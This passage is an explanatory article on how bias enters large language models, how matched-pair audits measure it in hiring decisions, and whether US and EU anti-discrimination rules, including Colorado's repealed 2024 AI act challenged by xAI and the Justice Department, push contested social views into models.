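# Bias in large language models and whether anti-discrimination rules force contested social views into them

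## How bias enters a language model and what the dispute is about

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Companies also use them to screen job applications, process loan files and draft medical summaries. In that work, a model's output can change with a person's race, sex or disability even when nothing else about the person changes. Governments have responded with rules against discrimination by AI systems. Critics, including the AI company xAI and the US Justice Department, say the rules make developers build one side's social views into their models. Civil rights groups reply that the rules govern decisions about people, and that following them makes models more accurate.

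In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested whether racial cues in a candidate's name change a model's hiring decisions. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a real job posting and a made-up candidate, and asked for a one-word answer, "yes" for a phone interview or "no" for a rejection. They then sent the same profile again, with the same schools, past jobs, age and gender, but changed the name, so that each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The candidate with the White name got the interview in 953 of those pairs, and the candidate with the Black name in 443.

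No programmer had written a rule about names into GPT-3.5-turbo. The difference came out of training.

### How a model comes by its answers

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. It predicts one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, adds it to the text and predicts again until the answer is complete.

The weights get their first values in pretraining. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the company's lawsuit against Colorado, illustrates the process with a sentence about a trip to San Francisco. The training software hides the last token, and the model predicts "Jose" after "San". The software then compares this prediction with "Francisco" and adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers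 repeat this kind of exercise over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months.

Training does not separate facts about language from the habits of the people who wrote the text. If most engineers in the training text are men, "he" is the better guess after "the engineer said that", and the model learns to predict it. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists gendered job descriptions and racially biased news articles as typical sources of bias. Political opinion can enter the same way. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three openly documented model families and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. Most of the text leaned neither way. In the largest dataset, about 4%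 of documents leaned left and 2% leaned right.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but often ignores instructions and makes things up. To turn it into an assistant, developers post-train it on prompts paired with good answers, then have people or another model rank several of its answers to the same prompt, and adjust the weights to favour the higher-ranked ones. The model picks up the preferences of whoever wrote the examples and ranked the answers. In the survey's example, a rater who keeps marking down answers in a certain dialect teaches the model to disfavour that dialect. Developers also write the guidelines that raters follow, and xAI points out that one company may reward bluntness on political topics where another penalises anything that might offend. xAI has a stake in describing this as editorial work, because the First Amendment protects editorial choices, but its technical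 account matches the neutral ones. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), which compares 29 models, reports that preferences between demographic groups are weak after pretraining and that post-training strengthens them.

The system prompt comes last. The software places this block of instructions before the user's message each time, without changing the model's weights. Examples include the line that made GPT-3.5-turbo a hiring manager and the published instruction that Grok 4.1 "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it can support them. Both the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people, can write such instructions. An employer can therefore change how a model screens applicants without retraining it.

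### Three things that go by the name of bias

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, notes that bias in statistics is a gap between an expected value and the true one, and that the word implies no blame. In the argument over AI, calling a model biased is nearly always a criticism, but people use the word for different things. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many never explained what harm the bias would do, or to whom.

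Bias can mean stereotyped or demeaning text, as when a model writes about nurses as women and criminals as immigrants, or treats some group as if it did not exist. Researchers call this representational harm. Bias can also mean an unequal decision about a person, such as a rejected loan or a lower salary offer, which they call allocational harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes unequal allocation as a direct consequence of biased representation. Blodgett and colleagues had earlier found that researchers assumed this link more often than they showed it. Thirty of the papers they reviewed gave unfair allocation as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

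A third issue is political slant, a systematic lean in a model's answers toward one side of a political dispute. It need not involve any individual. Ceron and colleagues measured it with 239 statements from European voting guides, such as the claim that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in many wordings and recorded whether the model consistently agreed, consistently disagreed or changed its answer.

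A language model can treat people unequally, for example by rating Black job applicants lower, and it can lean politically, for example by favouring free childcare. It can have either bias without the other, so evidence about one does not show whether it has the other. Much of the dispute concerns this difference, because anti-discrimination rules target unequal decisions while their critics fear political slant.

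### Treatment, impact and the matched pair

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. For example, a landlord tells a Black caller that the flat has gone, then offers a white caller a viewing an hour later. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice produces worse results for a protected group, whatever the intent. A warehouse that hires only people over 175 centimetres tall applies the same rule to everyone but turns away far more women than men. US employment law lets the employer defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it.

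Both can happen in a model. GPT-3.5-turbo showed a difference in treatment when it responded differently to different names. A model that marks down any gap in a work history would treat a given résumé the same under every name, but it might still reject more women, because more women take time out to raise children.

The matched-pair test is the standard way to detect a difference in treatment. It is older than language models. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan published an experiment in which they had sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. The version for language models replaces the employer with a model:

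- Write a profile, then copy it and change only the signs of a person's group, such as the name.
- Put both versions to the model with the same instructions.
- Count the pairs in which the two answers differ, and in which direction.

Pairs with identical answers contribute nothing to the gap. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White name got a "yes", *c* is the number with the reverse result and *N* is the total number of pairs, the gap in percentage points is 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *N*. For GPT-3.5-turbo, that is 100 × (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 points.

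Chance is unlikely to explain this result. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions should fall about evenly, some 698 each way. The usual check, McNemar's test, computes (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of split decisions in each direction. The result here is about 186, whereas chance alone would produce a value above 6.6 only about once in a hundred tries. Gao and colleagues also set the model to choose its most likely answer every time, which keeps random variation between runs small.

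Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to prose in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*. They gave ChatGPT thirty pairs of prompts for reference letters to surgical training programmes, changed only the applicant's name and pronouns within each pair, and compared the kinds of words in the letters.

However, a matched-pair test isolates sex or race only if the two versions differ in nothing else. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave models the same work history under the names Mrs. Emily Walker and Mr. Ryan Allen and asked for a salary estimate. Over 2,484 résumés, GPT-4o-mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter gave estimates that were $899 higher on average for the male versions. But the versions also differed in a few descriptive words, such as "understanding" for her and "technical" for him.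 When the researchers crossed names and descriptions on 300 of the résumés, GPT-4o-mini gave higher estimates for the masculine wording but showed no significant response to the male name, title and pronouns. Three other models in the same role responded to both. The test therefore measures a model's response to everything the experimenter changed, which may be more than sex or race, since even a name alone hints at income and schooling.

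The method can also miss disparate impact. The model that marks down career gaps would pass, since it gives both names the same score. Finding disparate impact requires comparing results across whole groups of real or realistic applicants, then judging whether the practice behind any difference is justified.

### What makes a position contested

Calling any behaviour "bias" is a value judgment, as Blodgett and colleagues argue. Some of these judgments attract very little dissent. Few people defend turning down a qualified applicant over a Black-sounding name, and federal law has forbidden it since 1964. Other judgments are political because they rest on contested social positions. Here, a contested social position means a view on which large parts of the public disagree and which no measurement can settle, because the disagreement is about what is fair or how to describe people.

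People also disagree about whether fairness means equal treatment or equal results. Suppose a screening model invites 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants to interview, but never changes its answer when the name on an application changes. People who want equal treatment see no discrimination in this, while people who want equal results see a ten-point gap that somebody ought to explain and perhaps remove. Gao and colleagues apply the equal-treatment standard when they object to bias toward Black names as much as bias toward white names. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered both ideas by banning "unlawful differential treatment or impact".

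People also disagree about whether to offset past discrimination. The Colorado law exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Defenders say such an exemption allows outreach to people whom earlier practices shut out. When the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit, it objected that the exemption allowed discrimination, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

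One example from the research concerns gender identity. Some language software identifies which person a pronoun refers to, and much of it is built on the assumption that everyone is either male or female. Blodgett and colleagues cite with approval a study that treats this assumption as a source of bias. Someone who believes there are two sexes and that pronouns should follow them would say the assumption is correct. The two sides would therefore interpret an instruction to "remove bias" from the software in opposite ways.

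### The claim as a chain of three links

The charge that anti-discrimination rules force contested views into models consists of three claims: a rule creates liability, the developer changes the model to avoid that liability, and the changed model then expresses a view. xAI's complaint asserts all three, and each can be true or false independently of the others.

**Liability.** According to xAI, the Colorado law required developers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination, with penalties of $20,000 per violation. As written, that is a real threat to developers. A rule that binds only the employer or the bank puts much less pressure on the company that trained the model, and a repealed rule puts no pressure on it. Colorado repealed and replaced its law on 14 May 2026, some six weeks before it was due to take effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long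 Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The law was still at the centre of the federal campaign against state AI laws in July, according to Sequeira (*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

xAI maintains that every way of complying with Colorado's law would alter the model's training data, internals or fine-tuning, but its own list of techniques includes rewriting the system prompt, which alters none of these. A developer might also comply by restricting how customers use the model. xAI's consumer terms already prohibit automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing, though its business terms do not expressly ban them. Developers also change their models for their own reasons. The audit by Gao and colleagues found that the advantage for White names was gone in every model released from 2024 on, although Colorado's law had not yet taken effect, so a change in a model's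 behaviour is not by itself evidence that a law caused it.

One mitigation technique in xAI's list takes a training sentence such as "he worked as an engineer" and adds a copy with "she". A model trained on both may stop guessing an engineer's sex. It may also begin to express a different view about why fewer women become engineers, which would be much closer to what xAI fears. Telling these effects apart requires comparing the same model's answers to political questions before and after the change. A left-leaning answer afterwards is weak evidence on its own, because Ceron and colleagues found that models' positions on eight policy issues closely followed the balance of opinion in their training text, and that most models already showed this pattern before post-training began.

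## What anti-discrimination rules require of AI systems

Most American discrimination law binds the employer, bank, landlord or other party that makes a decision about a person. Rules that predate language models apply in the same way whether a manager, a paper test or a language model screened the applicants.

### Disparate impact in employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers, employment agencies and unions from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that this ban covers disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma and a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither had much to do with performing the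 job well. The company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

Justice Department lawyers who want to narrow the doctrine summarised its procedure in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). A claim has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
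2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Women suing over the model that marks down any gap in a work history would first have to show that the gap penalty, and not some other part of the hiring process, lowers their pass rate. The employer would then have to show that avoiding gaps matters for the job. If the employer succeeded, the women would need to identify an alternative that picks good workers equally well, perhaps the same model without the penalty. The first step is harder with a language model, because people can't easily tell which part of a résumé produced a score. But if applicants show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated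 for analysis, the statute allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice.

In 1978 four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A model that invites 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants falls below this threshold, because 20 is about 67% of 30. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. Under the Guidelines, an employer that keeps using a procedure with an adverse impact must validate it by producing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance.

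The four-fifths rule is poor at detecting disparate treatment. GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap between White and Black names would pass the rule unless fewer than about 11% of the White-named candidates got an interview. An employer that rejected someone because of their name could still face a disparate-treatment claim, even if its selection rates passed the rule.

An employer also cannot fix a disparity by adding points to some people's scores. The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid adjusting test results, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. The employer has to change the practice for everyone, for instance by dropping the gap penalty. Title VII covers decisions about workers and applicants, so it does not apply to a chatbot's answer to a stranger's question about immigration policy.

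### Mobley v. Workday and the software vendor

Title VII does not mention software companies, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of whether a vendor can be liable alongside the employers that use its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, after more than a hundred applications he submitted through its platform were rejected. According to HR Dive, he brought claims under Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

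In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to the law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, Lin found it plausible that customers had delegated the traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. This reasoning depends on how much of the screening the product does, so it would be harder to apply to a company that trained a general-purpose model on which someone else built a screening tool.

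Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for applicants over 40 to pursue the age claim together. The central question was whether the system had a disparate impact on them, and Lin thought it could be answered with common evidence regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workday then argued that the age law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but neither binds courts in California, and Workday lost the argument. The court refused an immediate appeal in July 2026, two weeks after it kept claims under California law in the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

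The plaintiffs now want class actions for race, sex, age and disability as well, with a hearing in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that it also asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The case concerns two features that measure how well an application fits a job and a third that finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two different companies built them on different data, that each customer chooses its own settings, and that Workday "made none of the decisions" at issue. No court has yet decided whether the software put anyone at a disadvantage.

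### Colorado's 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which xAI later challenged, placed a duty directly on developers. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" resulting from the use of an AI system. Its list of protected traits was longer than Title VII's and included age, disability, reproductive health, veteran status and limited proficiency in English.

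The word "unlawful" suggests that the act borrowed its standard from existing law. If so, an employer with a valid business-necessity defence could still have used it. But the legislators never stated that defence explicitly, so a cautious developer could not have counted on it.

The definition had an exception for a company that used a system solely to test it for discrimination. The diversity exception covered only expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and did not mention choosing among the people who applied. It still favoured one purpose, because a company that expanded its pool for another reason, and disfavoured a protected group in doing so, could not rely on it.

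The main duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, which made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in them. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether a person could get education, work, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on what terms. Developers had to take reasonable care only against known or reasonably foreseeable risks from the system's intended and contracted uses.

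If the state's attorney general sued a developer that had met the act's other requirements, the court would presume that the developer had used reasonable care. Most of these requirements concerned disclosure. A developer had to tell deployers what kind of data it had trained on, how it had checked that data for bias, how it had evaluated the system and what it had done to mitigate discrimination. It also had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that its system had probably caused discrimination. The act did not require any particular change to a model. But a developer with no mitigation to describe would have been in a weak position, so companies selling systems for these uses did face the pressure that xAI complains of.

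Deployers also had to use reasonable care. They had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, inputs, outputs and performance measures, as well as any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination and the steps taken against it. Deployers with fewer than fifty employees were exempt from the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions.

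The act did not count chatbots as high-risk if they were subject to a policy against "generating content that is discriminatory or harmful". This condition would have had little effect on what chatbots could say, because a chatbot with no part in consequential decisions did not meet the main definition of high-risk even without such a policy, and one that was a substantial factor in those decisions lost the exemption. For ordinary conversation, the act required only that companies tell people they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious. It also ruled out any obligation that would adversely affect freedom of speech.

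The difficult case is a general-purpose model that a developer sells for hiring and other uses. The duty of care would have covered only the hiring, but the same weights produce both the interview decisions and the answers to political questions, so retraining the model for one could change the other.

### What replaced it

The Colorado legislature had already postponed its 2024 AI law from February to 30 June 2026 when it passed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that day. Its effective-date clause also covers the repeal, so, read literally, the 2024 duties remain law for the second half of 2026. In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*, the law firm Baker Botts describes the new date as a further delay.

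| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, for developers and deployers | None |
| Assessments | Yearly impact assessment by the deployer | None |
| Developer's documents | Uses, training data, limits, bias checks and mitigation | Uses, categories of training data, limits, instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Notice to the person | Before the decision, with reasons after an adverse one | Before the decision, with a description of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse one |
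| Correction and appeal | Correction of data; human review if technically feasible | Correction of data; human review if commercially reasonable |

Colorado's new AI law drops the old act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, along with its diversity exception. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement.

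Discrimination through AI remains illegal in Colorado because the state's general anti-discrimination laws still apply. Under section 6-1-1707 of the new act, both developers and deployers can be liable when an automated system materially influences a discriminatory decision, and the court divides fault between them according to their share in the violation. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

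If a vendor sells employers a résumé ranker that unlawfully pushes older applicants down the list, and an employer follows the list, both companies may be liable. If a manager instead pastes the résumés into a consumer chatbot whose maker neither offers it for hiring nor permits that use, only the employer is liable. The act generally voids contract clauses that would make a customer pay for the vendor's own discrimination. Using AI is not a defence for anyone. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut has similarly barred employers from using AI as a defence since October 2026.

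Colorado's new act is a partial retreat from regulating developers of hiring tools. Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 act. The new act also creates no new right to sue, but individuals can already sue under Colorado's discrimination laws, and section 6-1-1707 names developers as possible defendants. A company that sells a model for screening applicants therefore still has reason to test it for bias and perhaps to change it.

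The treatment of chatbots changed more clearly. A chatbot that provides information, recommendations or other content falls outside the new act if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its terms forbid using its output in them. This replaces the 2024 condition on the content of answers with one on how people use them, and a developer can meet the new condition without changing the model.

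### New York, Illinois, Texas and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies on public disclosure. An employer or employment agency that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race and ethnicity, but no result counts as failing. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, though a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. The law applies to the user of the tool, not its developer, and does not cover a chatbot's general answers.

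Illinois HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act. Employers may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even if they don't intend to discriminate. They also may not use postcodes as a stand-in for protected traits, and they must tell workers that they use AI for these decisions. Like the New York law, HB 3773 regulates employers and does not cover general conversation with AI systems.

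The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on the same day, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent, so a company that discovers its neutral-looking model rejects more women has no duty under the act to alter it. The ban covers developers and is not confined to fields such as hiring and lending, so as written it could extend to a chatbot, but only if the developer intended to discriminate unlawfully.

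The EU AI Act comes closest to prescribing how developers build a model. Its high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants, score people's credit, price life and health insurance or determine eligibility for public benefits. Developers of these systems must train and test them on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take measures to prevent and mitigate those biases. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias.

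None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU also has rules for general-purpose models, whatever their use. Developers must document their training data, including any methods they used to detect bias in it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and the act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the possible ones. The preamble guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. A regulator could still use the systemic-risk requirement to question a chatbot's general answers, which the American laws described here hardly allow.

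### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While states wrote rules for AI, the federal government moved to end disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). A president cannot repeal Title VII by executive order, but can decide which cases federal agencies pursue.

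On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel declaring the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. The office argued that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, and that employers who can be held liable on numbers alone will watch those numbers and make decisions by race to protect themselves. In its complaint, xAI applies much the same reasoning to developers.

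The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would lose such a suit. The case shows that the pressure exists, but also that Title VII already penalises an employer that yields to it without good grounds. The office replies that the incentive remains.

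The opinion would keep the three steps of a Title VII claim but make such claims much easier for employers to defend against. Applicants would have to prove that the challenged practice itself, and no outside factor, caused the disparity, and offer specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. The employer would need to show only that its practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. An employer might be able to justify the gap penalty by giving a plausible reason for disliking gaps, without studying whether they predict anything.

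Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the older standard in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the legal test for any screening device should be whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows thinks AI makes this more pressing because a system can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. This is a strong objection to the proposed test, because an employer could call a ranking convenient without knowing how the model produced it.

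The opinion does not bind the courts, and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII, as Crowell & Moring advise their clients. The EEOC can withdraw its own guidance, however, and has sent the White House a proposal to do so for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Withdrawal would remove the EEOC's backing for the four-fifths rule, but other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines, and the statute's procedure would remain. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

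The Justice Department's opinion complicates employers' immediate decision about whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unequal results, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The department considers even a change that is neutral on its face to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that tests a model, finds a gap and fixes it may therefore risk a federal claim, while one that stops testing may miss a disparity for which applicants can still sue.

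## The case that the rules put contested views into models

xAI and the Justice Department argue that a developer facing liability for unequal results will change its model, and that the changed model will then carry the state's opinions about fairness. They brought this case against Colorado's 2024 act in a lawsuit called *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI relies mainly on freedom of speech. The department relies on equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex.

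### From training choices to altered answers

xAI starts from the claim that building a model is a form of expression, like designing a video game or arranging a social media feed. In xAI's simplified example, a newly trained model links the basketball player Nikola Jokić to "basketball" with a weight of 0.6, and Shai Gilgeous-Alexander with a weight of 0.3. Asked for the best player, it names Jokić. A developer from Oklahoma City, where Gilgeous-Alexander plays, could fine-tune the model on text that favours the local star, raise the 0.3 to 0.9 and get the other answer. Real models don't store an opinion in a single number, but developers can push a model towards one opinion or another in roughly this way.

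xAI says it has made many such choices in building Grok, which it wants to be "maximally truth-seeking". Its published instructions for Grok 4.1 tell the model to look for sources from all sides of a controversy and to assume that opinions in the media are biased. Other developers choose differently. xAI points to Google's Gemini, which drew the American Founding Fathers and German soldiers of the 1940s as people of various ethnicities, and to the Chinese model DeepSeek, which answers questions about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position.

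Some of xAI's other examples are weaker. A blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to get petrol for the car. Only Grok answered "Drive", and xAI attributes the other answers to an "eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that the other models failed to account for the car needing to be at the station.

xAI says the 2024 act's duty of care applied to Grok because customers can use it to screen résumés or process mortgage applications. To comply, xAI says, it would have to redesign, retrain or constrain Grok. It might give some training data more weight, add guardrails that block certain answers, or suppress the internal components that contribute most to biased output. xAI builds its public chatbot and business products on the same general-purpose system, and it says it would have to alter its products nationwide to satisfy Colorado.

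The last step is that the altered model gives different answers. xAI predicts that users would receive only "sanitized versions" of Grok's output, and that "statistically accurate explanations" would disappear if they risked a worse outcome for a protected group. Suppose a landlord asks Grok which of three neighbourhoods has the most late rent payments. A correct answer might lead the landlord to avoid tenants from a mostly Black neighbourhood. A developer that could be liable for this has a reason to make Grok's answer vague, and a journalist who asks the same question would get the same vague answer. xAI argues that this would violate the journalist's right to receive information as well as its own right to speak.

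xAI supports the middle of this argument with research on mitigation techniques, but it cites no experiment in which reducing bias in hiring decisions changed a model's answers to political questions. Nor do its examples of slanted models involve an anti-discrimination rule. Gemini's images caused their controversy in February 2024, before anyone had introduced the Colorado bill. They show that a developer can build a contested view into a model, but Google did so without any pressure from this law.

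A developer may also be able to change the hiring product without changing the chatbot, for example by giving business customers separate instructions. xAI would then have a weaker claim that Colorado had changed what the public hears, but it could still object to the state's control over the business version.

xAI brought a separate speech claim against the act's disclosure duties. It would have had to publish a summary of how it managed the risk of algorithmic discrimination, and to describe its mitigation measures to customers. xAI argues that nobody can write such documents without taking a side on what counts as discrimination, because researchers disagree about how to measure bias and whether a given remedy is worth its cost in accuracy. As a less intrusive alternative, it suggests that Colorado test the models itself and publish the results.

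### The charge of false results

President Trump had made a similar charge in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He accused states of requiring companies to "embed ideological bias within models" and gave Colorado's law as his example, warning that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal treatment or impact.

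The order directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Secretary to identify state laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" and, as far as the law allows, to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides such state laws.

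The order does not describe a false result, but a hypothetical case can illustrate one. Suppose a model reads job applications and reports, without error, who knows a certain programming language. Of every 100 men who apply, 80 know it, and of every 100 women, 60 do. The employer interviews everyone who knows the language, so the women's interview rate is 75% of the men's, below the four-fifths rule of thumb. The developer could raise the ratio to 80% by making the model report that four more women in every 100 know the language, or by making it overlook five men in every 100 who do, since 60 is 80% of 75. Either way, the model would give false information about real people.

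Established disparate-impact law does not require this, because the business-necessity defence would normally let the employer keep the accurate model if the job requires the language. Colorado's act did not state that defence, and xAI complains that the act never explained how its test related to the traditional ones. A developer unsure of its defence might have distorted its model to avoid liability, so the charge that such rules lead to false results is stronger against a vague rule than against Title VII.

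The charge also assumes that the original output was true. That holds for the programming example, but not for the case where GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the same work history under a Black name and a White name. Because the qualifications were identical, the developer could make the answers match without falsifying anything about either candidate.

### The diversity exemption

xAI's argument about viewpoint depends on the 2024 act's exemption for systems used solely to widen a pool of people for the sake of diversity or to redress historical discrimination.

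Two employers might use the same model to choose who sees a job advertisement, one to attract more women and the other to attract more people from the town where it is opening an office. If the model showed the advertisement to fewer people over 60 in both cases, and that difference were otherwise unlawful, only the first employer could rely on the exemption. xAI concludes that Colorado objected only to what the state saw as "the wrong kind of disparate impact", and calls this "textbook viewpoint discrimination".

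Harmeet Dhillon, who leads the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, wrote in a social media post quoted by the Rocky Mountain Voice that exceptions for discrimination with "good purposes" force companies "to have their algorithms make value judgments". The exemption's wording gives this some support, because someone has to decide which past wrongs count as historical discrimination. xAI asks, for example, whether the term includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. But a company could avoid the question by not using the exemption, since the act permitted diversity outreach without requiring it.

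xAI also describes the exemption as a reward for building a biased model. On its account, a developer could keep its model truthful and risk penalties for any disparate impact, or build one to increase diversity and receive a "safe harbor". This overstates what the clause offered. Grok writes emails, analyses data and answers questions about the news, so no company could say that it offers Grok solely to widen an applicant pool. Tilting Grok's answers towards diversity would not have brought it within the exemption.

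The viewpoint argument is stronger because the clause favoured one social aim by name. But the argument is about a company's reason for using a system, and a company could widen its applicant pool without having the model express any opinion about diversity.

### The Justice Department's equal protection arguments

The Justice Department (2026) was blunter when it joined the case. Dhillon said that laws requiring companies "to infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology are illegal". The department argued both that Colorado's act compelled companies to discriminate and that it authorised them to.

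The argument about compulsion concerns the companies that use a model. The department's complaint, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, starts from these companies' duty to monitor a system's results, assess the risk of unlawful differences and correct them, even though no court has found anything unlawful. The department argues that disparities will inevitably appear and that companies will adjust their systems to remove them, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

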